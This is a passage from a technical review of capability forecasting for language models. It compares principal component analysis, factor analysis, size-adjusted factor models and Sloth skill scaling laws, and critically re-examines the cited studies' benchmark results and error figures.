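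Predictions from a new model's actual first component alone had a typical error (root mean square) of 6.8 points, compared with 8.0 from its Elo rating, 10.2 from its training computation and 14.6 from its release date.

For real forecasts, they first used a straight line to predict the component or the Elo rating from computation or release date, and then used that prediction to predict the benchmark score. They measured the forecast errors only on frontier models, those not beaten by any model that was released earlier or trained with less computation.

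| Intermediate step | Error starting from computation (points) | Error starting from release date (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using the first component as an intermediate step improved the forecasts from either starting point. But each group had very few frontier models, and some forecasts reached only two months ahead, so the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 means little. The six targets were also all question-and-answer benchmarks from the same leaderboard, and none included agent tasks.

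Pimpale and colleagues switched from PCA to Elo ratings to forecast agent benchmarks, because many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores that PCA needs. They forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 66% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. For agents with simple software around the model, they forecast 54% and 55% respectively. These forecasts use no principal components, so their accuracy is evidence only about Elo ratings and release dates, even though they are often mentioned together with observational scaling laws.

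The gap between 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified points to a difficulty for any capability vector. A vector that describes only the model must give the same forecast for every system built on it, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software and 62% in the best public system built on it.

### Agent benchmarks in 2026

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) measures this difficulty. It applies PCA to the scores of 16 model-harness combinations on 54 benchmarks, where a harness is the software that lets a model use tools. The first two components explain 77% of the variance. One follows the model's ability and the other follows the effect of the harness. Among the eight models that used the same harness, the first component explains 74% and the second only 8%, which is roughly what noise alone would produce from the remaining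 variance. The research group should therefore use one harness throughout its new test or include the harness as a separate predictor.

The first component is about as dominant on current agent tasks as it was on the question-and-answer benchmarks of 2024. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar in their larger table, which includes many agent benchmarks. They recovered hidden scores best with two factors, and adding more increased the errors. All 133 benchmarks had positive weights on the first factor. The second factor had coding and long documents at one end, and web search by agents and competition mathematics at the other. It may partly reflect the age of the benchmarks, since several in the search and mathematics group date from 2026 and several in the coding and long-document group are much older. *BenchScope* (2026) describes a clearer effect of age within SWE-bench Verified,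 where the second component separates agents from 2024 from those of 2025.

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheap tests can predict agent performance, which high shares of variance do not prove. For 14 recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, they predicted scores on four agent benchmarks from each model's answers to 100 questions, picked from nearly 60,000 in 19 ordinary benchmarks. When they withheld one model at a time, the average error was 3.8 points, ranging from 2.1 on SWE-bench Verified to 5.8 on GAIA, a test of research with web browsing.

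The result shows that much of current agent performance is predictable without running an agent, but it doesn't test PCA, because the method uses the other models' agent scores to pick the questions. The errors are probably slightly too low, because 11 of the 14 models have a close relative in the set, such as Claude Opus 4.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 2.1-point error on SWE-bench Verified is also less impressive than it looks, because the rank correlation there was only 0.67, the lowest of the four, which suggests that the models' scores were close together.

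The choice of questions for SWE-bench Verified is a warning about old weights. Only 7 of the 100 involve writing code, and 65 involve images, although the benchmark itself is text-only programming. Song and colleagues explain that most of their models can already answer the coding questions, so those questions no longer separate them. In 2024 HumanEval had the largest weight in the agent formulas. A formula that relied on it today would have almost no differences to work with. (With 14 models and so many candidate questions, some of the image questions may also be there by chance.)

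Not every agent benchmark shares the general factor. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely, such as AgentHarm, which measures whether they refuse harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. The first component explained 49% of the variance, or 41% when the analysis used ranks, and parallel analysis on the ranks kept no components. A vector built from capability scores is therefore unlikely to help much in predicting safe behaviour. Small samples can also mislead. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 in an earlier set of seven models, but 0.02 across all 18.

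### Base models with different components

Forecasts across families also require the components to mean the same thing for different kinds of models. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, checked this on 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, mostly base models trained further on particular data. Over the whole leaderboard, the first three components explained 76%, 15% and 6% of the variance, almost the same total as in Ruan and colleagues' table.

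They then ran PCA separately on the adaptations of each of the eight most common base models, and measured how far apart the resulting three-component spaces were, with 0 meaning that they coincide. Five of the base models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) had spaces within 0.03 of each other. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B were 0.05 apart, but between 0.23 and 0.36 from those five. Qwen2.5 0.5B was at least 0.28 from every other model. It is by far the smallest of the eight, and its adaptations may score too low on the hard benchmarks to differ there.

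This is compatible with the high share of variance in the pooled table. Most of that variance comes from differences between base models, such as size and training data, whereas adaptations of one base model differ mainly in what their makers trained them to do afterwards. A vector computed from the whole leaderboard may describe differences between base models well but differences between adaptations badly. When Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models built on Qwen2.5 14B and estimated them, they got clearly lower errors by using only other adaptations of that model than by using the whole leaderboard.

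Researchers trained several models on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and measured how the models' scores in difficult mathematics changed. The experiment shows that the relation between two benchmarks can depend on the base model.

| Base model | IFEval before and after | Mathematics before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |
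| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |

Jin and colleagues interpret the Qwen models' gains as evidence that following instructions helps with mathematics. In the other two models, a large gain in one of these skills came with no gain in the other. A regression fitted to the Qwen models would therefore wrongly predict an improvement in Llama 3 8B, even though Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models have nearly identical component spaces.

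Later components are the least stable. *BenchScope* applies PCA to results on the individual programming problems in BigCodeBench. Only the first two components reappear across different subsets of the models, which is a concern for a method whose agent forecasts use a third component. Before relying on a third component, the research group could split its fifty-five models into halves, keeping each model family together, and check whether both halves produce a similar one.

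## Factor analysis: separating shared ability from benchmark-specific error

PCA analyses all the variance in a score table, including variance found on only one benchmark. An AI model may do well on a science test because it reasons well, because its training data contained some of the questions, or because it made lucky guesses. Only the reasoning ability is likely to help it on a new task. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests, is designed to separate the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each one.

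### The factor model

In its simplest form, which Kearns sets out, the factor model is

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one AI model's standardised scores and f is a shorter list of hidden factors. L holds the loadings, which give the strength of each score's dependence on each factor, and e contains one error term per benchmark. The error terms are unrelated to the factors and to each other, so two benchmarks can correlate only through the factors. If the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the correlation matrix S splits into two parts:

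S = LLᵀ + Ψ.

Ψ has the error variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A benchmark's squared loadings add up to its shared variance, or communality, and the rest of its variance is benchmark-specific.

Suppose a single ability affects three invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Loading | Shared variance | Specific variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
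| Trivia | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9 for science, 0.8 for reading and 0.5 for trivia, science and reading correlate at 0.72, science and trivia at 0.45, and reading and trivia at 0.40. An analyst can recover the loadings from these correlations alone. For example, the squared loading of science is 0.72 × 0.45/0.40 = 0.81, which gives a loading of 0.9. Two benchmarks are not enough, because a correlation of 0.8 could come from loadings of 0.8 and 1 or from two loadings of 0.89.

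With more benchmarks, the correlations rarely fit the model exactly, and the analyst needs a procedure that finds the closest fit. One of these is principal axis factoring:

1. Guess each benchmark's shared variance. The usual guess is the share that a regression on the other benchmarks explains.
2. Replace the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with these guesses.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the altered matrix, keep the first few, and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The results are the loadings.
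4. Add up each benchmark's squared loadings to get a new estimate of its shared variance.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

In the example, the first guesses are 0.55, 0.53 and 0.21. One round changes them to 0.65, 0.61 and 0.26, and further rounds bring them to the true values of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.25. The procedure is PCA on a matrix with the specific variance removed.

### What PCA does with the same scores

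A full set of principal components reproduces every score exactly, so it leaves no error term. Keeping only the first few components leaves residuals, but these are usually correlated across benchmarks, unlike the errors in the factor model, which are assumed to be uncorrelated.

In the example, the first principal component correlates with science, reading and trivia at 0.89, 0.87 and 0.71. Trivia's 0.71 is well above its true loading of 0.5 because the component contains some of trivia's own error. If this component were all the benchmarks had in common, science and trivia would correlate at 0.63 instead of 0.45. PCA overstates the correlation because it also fits the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix.

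PCA and factor analysis agree when every benchmark has the same amount of specific variance. Equal specific variance adds the same number to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, which raises all the eigenvalues by that number and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Statisticians call this case probabilistic PCA. *HePPCAT* (2021) notes that fitting it by maximum likelihood gives the same space as ordinary PCA, while fitting a general factor analysis model does not. Factor analysis extends probabilistic PCA by giving each variable its own noise level, as *σ-PCA* (2023) explains. When the noise levels differ, the principal components of the observed scores differ from those of the underlying signal (*Feature Selection for Latent Factor Models*, 2024).

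Real benchmarks differ in how noisy they are. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) estimated the reliability of 12 tests, which is roughly the share of variance that is not measurement error. Reliability was 0.99 for GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, and 0.72 for a set of 29 mathematics questions.

The difference matters for prediction if the new task depends on the shared ability. Factor analysis can estimate that ability with a weighted sum of the scores. With one factor, each weight is proportional to the benchmark's loading divided by its specific variance, so science gets seven times the weight of trivia, compared with only 1.3 times in the first principal component. The table compares the methods on the three benchmarks and on a set of twelve, with four of each kind and independent errors.

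| Estimate of the ability | Variance explained, 3 benchmarks | Variance explained, 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Factor score | 86% | 96% |
| First principal component | 81% | 95% |
| Plain average | 79% | 94% |

With three benchmarks, the first component explains 81%, the same as the science test alone. With twelve, the three methods are nearly equal, because independent errors cancel out in any reasonable average. The results of PCA and factor analysis become more similar as benchmarks are added, provided that each factor affects more and more of them. The research group, with its twelve benchmarks, could therefore expect only a small gain from switching methods if one ability accounts for most of the variation in its scores. The gain could be larger for a factor that affects only two or three benchmarks.

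Near-copies of a benchmark distort both PCA and factor analysis. The copies have errors in common, which factor analysis counts as shared ability. In the earlier table with benchmarks A, B and C, a single factor has a loading of 0.55 on A. Adding the copy of C lowers this to 0.24, while C and its copy load at 0.97. The factor then explains only 6% of the variance in A, compared with 20% for the first principal component, so the copy distorts factor analysis more than PCA.

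Specific variance can also be useful. If a table has only one programming benchmark, factor analysis assigns any programming skill unrelated to the other benchmarks to that benchmark's error term. In Ruan and colleagues' agent forecasts, the programming benchmark HumanEval had the largest weight. Discarding that skill could therefore make factor analysis predict agent tasks worse than PCA with enough components.

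### Rotation and factor scores

With two or more factors, the correlations do not determine the loadings uniquely. Suppose two mathematics tests correlate at 0.64, two language tests also correlate at 0.64, and each mathematics test correlates with each language test at 0.18. Two sets of loadings fit these correlations equally well.

| Benchmarks | General | Contrast | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
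| Both mathematics tests | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Both language tests | 0.64 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

The first pair of factors describes a general ability and a contrast between subjects, much like Hotelling's components, while the second describes two separate abilities. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees converts one description into the other, and the scores cannot determine which is right. Analysts usually choose a rotation that makes the factors easy to interpret. Varimax, for example, is designed to find uncorrelated factors that each load heavily on a few benchmarks and hardly at all on the rest. Oblimin allows the factors to correlate.

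Rotating the factors does not change a linear forecast that uses all of them, just as the choice of axes does not in PCA, but it does change the individual scores. In the example, general ability correlates at only 0.71 with mathematical ability.

Factor scores are not uniquely determined, even after the analyst has chosen a rotation. In the science, reading and trivia example, each AI model has three known scores and four unknowns (one ability and three errors). The best estimate of the ability explains 86% of its variance, and the benchmark scores contain no information about the other 14%. Two sets of ability values could both fit the scores perfectly and have a correlation as low as 0.73 with each other. With the twelve benchmarks, this minimum rises to 0.92.

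This is a bigger problem for measuring a model's ability than for forecasting. A forecaster can use the best estimate of that ability, a fixed weighted sum of benchmark scores, as a capability vector in the same way as principal components.

### Early studies of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, were the first to apply factor analysis to a varied set of language models. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. They used oblimin rotation, which allows factors to correlate, and the correlations between factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

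The factor analysis fit the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70. This index runs from 0 (a model that assumes no correlations) to 1 (a perfect fit), and Kearns gives 0.90 as the usual minimum. Burnell and colleagues expected a low value because their sample was so small. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, found three similar factors.

A few unusual models strongly influence those factors, however. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor and account for 78% of the variance in its scores. No other model scored above 1.04. The smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.0 on the language modelling factor and accounts for 56% of the variance in those scores. The reasoning factor therefore mainly separates two models from the other 27, and a different sample might not have produced it.

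Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in their 12 tests. In human intelligence tests, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

The researchers had expected four abilities known from human psychology, including reasoning and quantitative knowledge, with a general ability above them. That model gave negative error variances, which are impossible. Models with one or two factors fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading, and allowed the errors of three pairs of tests to correlate, including the European and American history tests, which correlated at 0.97.

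This version had a comparative fit index of 0.984, but the researchers got it by adjusting the factor model to the data, and they didn't test the final version on new AI models or tasks. Nine of the 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and three of those nine drew on the same elementary mathematics questions. The 65.6% is therefore partly due to similar tests. Model size, which neither study's factor model includes, may also explain some of it.

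### Eight factors from 44 tasks

In *IQ Test for LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues compare factor analysis directly with PCA. They ran 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks, with three prompts per task, and used DeepSeek-R1 to mark most of the written answers. They then applied principal axis factoring with varimax rotation and kept eight factors.

| Factor | Examples of tasks with high loadings |
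|---|---|
| General language understanding | Paraphrase detection, film reviews |
| Entailment and bias | QNLI and RTE (does one text follow from another?), BBQ (social bias) |
| Long documents | CoQA and SQuAD (questions about a text), XSum (summaries) |
| Truthful instruction-following | Open-ended writing |
| Specialist knowledge | MedQA (medicine), BoolQ (yes/no questions) |
| Social and ethical judgment | CivilComments (offensive comments) |
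| Precision | SQuALity (summaries), mathematics |
| Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA |

Some of these factor names rest on little evidence. No task has a loading above 0.38 on the social and ethical factor, so that factor accounts for at most about 14% of the variance in any task.

Maimon and colleagues argue that the factors reflect what tasks demand rather than superficial traits such as format. Their appendix gives some evidence against this, reporting that the main tasks on most factors share an output format, with classification tasks on three factors and written answers on three others. Shared variance therefore does not always reflect shared ability. The table could also include models that gave only half of their answers in a valid format, so some factors may partly measure formatting failures.

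Such problems may have affected some of the rankings. Falcon-7B-Instruct and the Koala models, small chatbots from 2023, do best on entailment and bias. Pythia-Chat-7B, another small model, shares the lead in graduate-level reasoning with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maimon and colleagues attribute these results to the models' training data, but scoring failures like those in the Joint Research Centre's table could also explain them.

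### The comparison with PCA

The main evidence against PCA is a comparison with Chatbot Arena. Maimon and colleagues ranked models by the average of their eight factor scores and compared this ranking with the Arena's. For the 13 models in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.73 with factor analysis and 0.28 with PCA. They conclude that PCA mixes shared performance with task-specific effects and so fails to capture the abilities that people value.

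But averaging principal components makes little sense, because the result depends on their signs, which are arbitrary. In the rotation example, the average of the mathematics and language factors is proportional to general ability. PCA typically produces something like the general and contrast factors instead, and their average is proportional to mathematical ability, or to language ability if the sign of the contrast is reversed. Eight components can be averaged in 128 ways that differ only in the choice of signs, counting a ranking and its reverse as one. Maimon and colleagues do not explain how they chose the signs.

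A rough calculation shows that averaging the eight components could produce a correlation as low as the reported 0.28, even if the first component predicted Arena rankings very well. Suppose the first component correlates with Arena rankings at 0.86, as a plain average of the task scores does, and the other seven are unrelated to them. If all eight components are uncorrelated with each other and on the same scale, their average will correlate with the rankings at 0.86/√8 = 0.30. A fairer test would have used the first component alone or fitted a regression on two or three components.

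In the same paper, the figure for the plain average is 0.86, compared with 0.73 for the factor scores, so the plain average was the better predictor of Arena rankings. Maimon and colleagues attribute its success to a few tasks and argue that the factors are better for understanding a model's strengths. They may be right about understanding, but the Arena comparison doesn't support a claim that the factors predict better.

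The average of the factor scores also has problems. It gives the weak social and ethical factor as much weight as general language understanding, and it includes the entailment and bias factor, which correlates with the Arena at −0.81. The researchers suggest that people dislike the cautious, formal answers of models that score well on this factor. But small, old chatbots score highest on it, so the correlation may instead arise because people prefer better models.

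Thirteen models are also too few to settle the question. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.3 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.73, and −0.3 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.28. The researchers got similar results when they left out one model at a time, but this shows only that no single model accounted for the result. The Arena ranking is also only one target, so even a clear advantage in predicting it would be weak evidence about other tasks.

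Other parts of the comparison have similar weaknesses. Model rankings on matching factors and components correlate at only 0.49 to 0.73, which Maimon and colleagues take as evidence that PCA finds a different structure. Rotation alone could explain much of this, since general and mathematical ability correlated at 0.71 in an example where both descriptions fitted equally well. Factor analysis also reproduces the correlations between tasks more accurately, but it is designed to do so. Maimon and colleagues counted it as a strength that the factors hardly changed after tasks or models were removed, but they attributed similar stability in the principal components to PCA's focus on overall variance.

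### Predictions for unseen tasks

Maimon and colleagues also state that PCA predicts unseen tasks and models much less accurately than factor analysis does. This would be the most relevant result for a forecaster, but the main text and appendices give error figures only for factor analysis.

The analysis withheld each task in turn, computed the factors from the other 43 tasks, estimated the withheld task's loadings from the results of 12 varied models, and predicted the scores of the other 48 models. For tasks that the factors cover well, such as RTE and BoolQ, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.85. Errors were higher for tasks that the factors cover less well, such as bAbI, which asks questions about simple made-up stories. Some tasks also have near-copies in the table, such as the two versions of HotpotQA, so withholding one does not make it a truly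 new task.

Estimating eight loadings from 12 results is risky because, if the models are chosen at random, the expected squared error on new models is about 3.7 times the variance that the factors cannot explain. Choosing varied models, as Maimon and colleagues did, reduces this multiple. With the research group's 15 results, the multiple would be about 2.3 for eight factors but only 1.2 for two. The group should therefore not copy the eight-factor solution, even if all eight factors are real.

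The factors described newer models less accurately. When the researchers computed the factors from 48 earlier models, the normalised squared error was 0.10 for those models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for newer ones. They call the error for newer models moderately higher and consider the factors largely stable, but it is three to four times as large. The test also used the new models' actual scores to place them on the factors, so forecasting their scores on a task they had not yet been tested on would probably be harder.

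To compare the two methods fairly, the research group could keep the same number of dimensions from both, fit the same regression to the same fifteen results, and measure the errors on withheld tasks. In the twelve-benchmark example, the methods differed by only one percentage point of variance explained. If the real difference is that small, the group would need very many withheld tasks to detect it.

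## Accounting for model size, and a test on nineteen withheld tasks

Factor analysis separates out the variation specific to each benchmark, but the variation that benchmarks share may still mostly reflect model size, because bigger AI models do better on most tasks. The leading factor or component could therefore be little more than an indirect measure of parameter count. Kearns argues that this has happened in both the factor studies and Ruan and colleagues' PCA, and proposes a statistical model that takes size as an input.

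### How much of the first component is size

Kearns ran PCA nineteen times on the scores of 4,395 AI models, leaving out a different BIG-Bench Hard subtask each time. The first component explained at least 73% of the variance in every run. In the run without the "geometric shapes" subtask, it explained 76%, and a curve based on the logarithm of parameter count explained 52.8% of the component's own variance. Through the first component, model size therefore accounts for about 40% of the total variance in that run (0.76 × 0.528). Another 36% is general performance that parameter count does not explain.

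Model size therefore explains about half of the variance in the first component. Burnell and colleagues found a similar share for their comprehension factor, which correlated at 0.70 with log size (49% of its variance). Ilić and Gignac found that size explained only 25% of the variance in their general factor. When Kearns removed the part of each subtask's scores that size predicts, the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, so a strong general component remained.

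Part of the unexplained half probably reflects the amount and quality of the training text, which parameter count leaves out.

Size also doesn't raise all scores equally. In Kearns's data, it explained 52% of the variance in a subtask about humorous misspellings of names ("ruin names"), but only 12% in one about liars and truth-tellers. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that log size explained 81% of the variance in scores for recalling facts from training, and about 50% for linguistic competence. Factual recall scores also rose twice as fast with log size as linguistic competence scores did.

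### A common scale or a confounder

A forecaster may want a component that tracks model size. Older pupils read better than younger ones, and anyone predicting which pupils can manage a book should use their full reading ability, including the part that came with age. Similarly, if a new task gets easier with scale, removing size from the capability vector discards useful information.

Model size can confound the correlation between two abilities, because unrelated skills can look like a single ability if both improve with scale. A first component interpreted as "general intelligence" may therefore reflect how much computing power developers had available to train their models.

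A small invented example is consistent with both readings. Suppose a mathematics score is 0.8 times a model's standardised log size plus 0.6 times a mathematical ability unrelated to size. A reading score has the same form but uses a separate reading ability, and neither score has measurement error. The two scores correlate at 0.64, which happens to match the average in Kearns's data, and the first component explains 82% of the variance. The table shows the share of a new task's variance that different predictors explain.

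| What the new task depends on | First component | Both components | Both components and log size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 78% | 78% | 100% |
| Mathematical ability only | 11% | 61% | 100% |
| Size and mathematical ability equally | 74% | 99% | 100% |

When the task depends on both, two components are nearly enough and adding size hardly helps. Adding size helps much more when the task depends on mathematical ability alone, because subtracting the effect of size from the mathematics score isolates that ability. A forecaster choosing between models of similar size is in much the same position, since size cannot distinguish them.

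Even for that task, most of the first component's shortfall comes from leaving out the second component, which an analyst can add back without knowing any model's size.

### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns adds size to the basic factor model, in which hidden factors and benchmark-specific errors produce the scores. Let n be an AI model's parameter count, f its list of capabilities and y′ its list of transformed scores. The structured capabilities model is then

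f = w log n + ε, and y′ = Lf + e.

The weights w give the effect of size on each capability. The term ε allows a model to be better or worse than others of its size. Without it, every capability would be a multiple of log size. L and e are the loadings and errors, as before.

The transformation deals with the fact that scores follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. For each subtask, Kearns fitted such a curve to the raw scores, starting from the guessing rate c. A score y then becomes

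y′ = β + (1/α) ln((y − c)/(1 − y)),

where α is the steepness of the curve and β its midpoint. This is a logit with an allowance for guessing. It also has a simple reading, because it solves the fitted curve backwards. If a model with 7 billion parameters scores what the curve predicts for 14 billion, its transformed score is the logarithm of 14 billion.

Kearns fitted five-factor versions with and without model size, and with raw and transformed scores. The table shows what share of the shared variance each of the largest factors explains, and how well the log of model size predicts that factor.

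| Scores | Size included? | Largest factors | R² with log size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |

Kearns concludes that including size reveals the dominant factor to be illusory. The middle row casts doubt on this, because the dominant factor had already split up when the scores were transformed, before size entered the model. Adding size then changed the shares by at most one percentage point. The raw percentage scale seems a more likely cause of the dominant factor, just as it produced a spurious second component in the earlier example. The factors in the last row also follow size about as closely as those in the other rows, as expected, since the model makes capabilities depend on size instead of removing its effect from them.

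The evidence from model fit is mixed too. Including size made the absolute fit slightly worse, with the comparative fit index falling from 0.984 to 0.978. It improved the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards likelihood and penalises extra parameters, from 222,703 to 219,439 (lower is better). But knowing any variable that correlates with the scores raises their likelihood. We would expect an improvement of roughly this size if the scores could predict half the variance in log size, so it adds little to the evidence from the correlations.

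In Kearns's reading, one of the three large factors covers simple counting and parsing and starts to rise at small model sizes. Another rises later and covers sarcasm, causal judgement and short chains of reasoning. The third appears mostly in the largest models and covers puzzles that require keeping track of several changing facts. These could be separate abilities that arrive in order. They could also be easy, medium and hard levels of one ability, because small models all score near the guessing rate on the hardest puzzles, so those puzzles don't distinguish between them.

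### Predicting the top fifth on each withheld subtask

Whatever the factors mean, they may predict new tasks better than principal components do. Kearns tested this as follows:

1. Remove one subtask, and estimate five capabilities per AI model from the other eighteen, once with the structured model and once with PCA.
2. Sort the AI models by their scores on the removed subtask, and fit a linear regression from capabilities to transformed scores on the bottom 80% (about 3,500 models).
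3. Predict the transformed scores of the top 20% (about 880 models).

As a baseline, Kearns also made predictions from log size alone. The setup comes close to testing the hardest of the three claims discussed earlier, which is about predicting how stronger models will do on a new task. It is a little harder than a real forecast because sorting models by their scores on the target subtask puts lucky ones into the top group, so every method will tend to predict too low.

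The table gives the mean squared errors in transformed units, which cannot be compared with errors in percentage points.

| Withheld subtasks | Structured model | PCA | Size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nineteen | 1.156 | 1.473 | 3.561 |
| "Temporal sequences" only | 5.879 | 10.087 | 25.289 |
| The other eighteen | 0.89 | 0.99 | 2.35 |

The clearest result is that PCA and the structured model both had a lower error than model size alone on all nineteen subtasks. PCA cut the error by more than half, which it could not have done if the principal components were only a stand-in for size.

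The structured model and PCA are much closer in accuracy. On average the structured model's error was 22% lower, and its error was lower on 12 of the 19 subtasks. But 70% of the total gap comes from one subtask, "temporal sequences", which involves working out when a person could have visited a place, given where they were at other times. Without that subtask, the structured model's error was only 10% lower.

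Near-perfect scores may explain why this subtask has such large errors, because logits magnify small differences near 100%. On its 250 four-option questions, going from 248 right answers to 249 moves the transformed score 29 times as far as going from 125 to 126. The formula also divides by the steepness of each subtask's curve, so errors on different subtasks are on different scales, and a plain average weights some subtasks far more than others.

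The structured model's four largest wins, on "temporal sequences" followed by "navigate", "web of lies" and "ruin names", account for more than the whole gap. On the remaining fifteen subtasks, PCA's average error was slightly lower, 0.68 against 0.69. Judging the structured model without its four best results would be unfair, but the figures do suggest that it has a large advantage on a few subtasks rather than a small one on most.

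Kearns reports a t-test with p = 0.637, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good. An unpaired test on the published errors gives the same figure, but it treats the two methods' errors as if they came from different subtasks. A paired test is more suitable because it compares the methods on each subtask.

| Test on the published errors | p |
|---|---|
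| Unpaired t-test (Kearns) | 0.64 |
| Sign test (12 wins in 19) | 0.36 |
| Paired t-test | 0.18 |
| Paired t-test without "temporal sequences" | 0.15 |

The evidence for the structured model is therefore stronger than Kearns's own test suggests, but still weak. (Removing "temporal sequences" lowers p slightly, although it removes most of the gap, because it also removes most of the variation between subtasks.)

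Comparing the two methods' errors as a ratio removes differences in scale between subtasks, because the units cancel within each one. PCA's error was typically 11% higher than the structured model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% lower to 34% higher. If the true difference is 11%, it would take nearly 60 subtasks for the average difference to be two standard errors from zero. It would take more if some subtasks were near-copies of each other, like those about penguins in a table and coloured objects.

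### What the nineteen subtasks leave open

Even a decisive win for the structured model would not have shown that PCA lost because it maximises variance, since the two methods differed in three ways. The structured model included an error term for each subtask and used every AI model's parameter count, while PCA did neither. The structured model also worked from transformed scores, while PCA worked from raw percentages, although both had to predict transformed scores. Kearns ran PCA on raw percentages because Ruan and colleagues had done so, but this puts PCA at a disadvantage near the top of the scale, where percentages bunch together and the test takes place.

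A fairer comparison would vary these features one at a time. The easiest first step would be to run PCA on the transformed scores and add log size to the regression. If the PCA model's error fell to 1.16, there would be no reason to prefer the factor model for prediction. In the earlier table, transforming the scores broke up the dominant factor even without accounting for size, which suggests that much of the difference could disappear.

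All nineteen subtasks also come from one collection and use multiple choice. The scoring takes the option to which the AI model assigns the highest probability, so every model always gives an answer. This avoids the unfinished answers that spoiled the Joint Research Centre's example, but the test cannot show how well either method predicts scores on tasks in a different format. A method that accurately predicts scores on one subtask from the other eighteen may do much worse at predicting scores on long computer tasks.

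Kearns's regressions each had about 3,500 results, so estimating five weights added almost nothing to the error. For the research group, with fifteen results, the choice between five dimensions and two would probably matter more than the choice between factors and components.

### Sloth

Kearns's model needs a new AI model's benchmark scores, or can guess them only from its size. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, set out to forecast the scores of models that nobody has trained yet. The name is short for "skills scaling laws". For skill k of a model with s parameters, trained on t tokens, the formula is

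skill = αₖ + βₖ₁ log s + βₖ₂ log t + βₖ₃ log s × log t.

The constant αₖ differs between model families and measures how efficiently a family turns resources into skill k. The β weights are the same for every family, so one small model is enough to estimate a new family's constants. Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few skills, passed through an S-shaped curve. Unlike Kearns's model, the formula has no term for an individual model's deviation, so it assigns the same skills to any two models from one family with the same size and training text.

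Sloth needs fewer parameters because benchmarks share skills. With 12 benchmarks, 30 model families and three skills, its basic form has 159 parameters. Fitting a separate curve relating score to training computation for each benchmark, with a constant for each family, would require 396.

In their three-skill model, Maia Polo and colleagues labelled the skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depends mainly on the number of parameters and only slightly on the amount of training text, while knowledge depends strongly on both. Instruction tuning, a later stage of training that leaves the parameter count unchanged, greatly improves instruction following but has mixed effects on reasoning. If these patterns are right, subtracting a single size effect from every benchmark score would correct some skills too much and others too little.

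In the main experiment, the researchers withheld all but the smallest model of a family and predicted the larger models' scores. For comparison, they adapted PCA by predicting each principal component from training computation, with a constant for each family, and converting the predicted components back into benchmark scores. Sloth often had lower errors than PCA, but for the CodeGen family, PCA with three components was slightly better on the leaderboard's first version, with an average error of 1.7 points against 2.1.

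The results for Yi 1.5, a family from the Chinese company 01.AI, help to explain where Sloth's advantage comes from.

| Method | Average error for Yi 1.5 (points) |
|---|---|
| PCA and computation, three components | 3.9 |
| Sloth with a fixed S-shaped curve, three skills | 3.0 |
| Computation, separate curve for each benchmark | 2.3 |
| Parameters and tokens, no shared skills | 1.8 |
| Sloth with a learned curve, three skills | 1.7 |

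Fitting the shape of the curve to the data helped Sloth more than replacing PCA with skills did. The version with no shared skills did nearly as well as the best one. This result comes from a single model family with only two larger models to predict, but it fits the researchers' observation that PCA with computation often gives curves that are too flat and so underestimates bigger models. That weakness comes at least partly from the straight lines on either side of the components, and is weak evidence about whether PCA found good directions.

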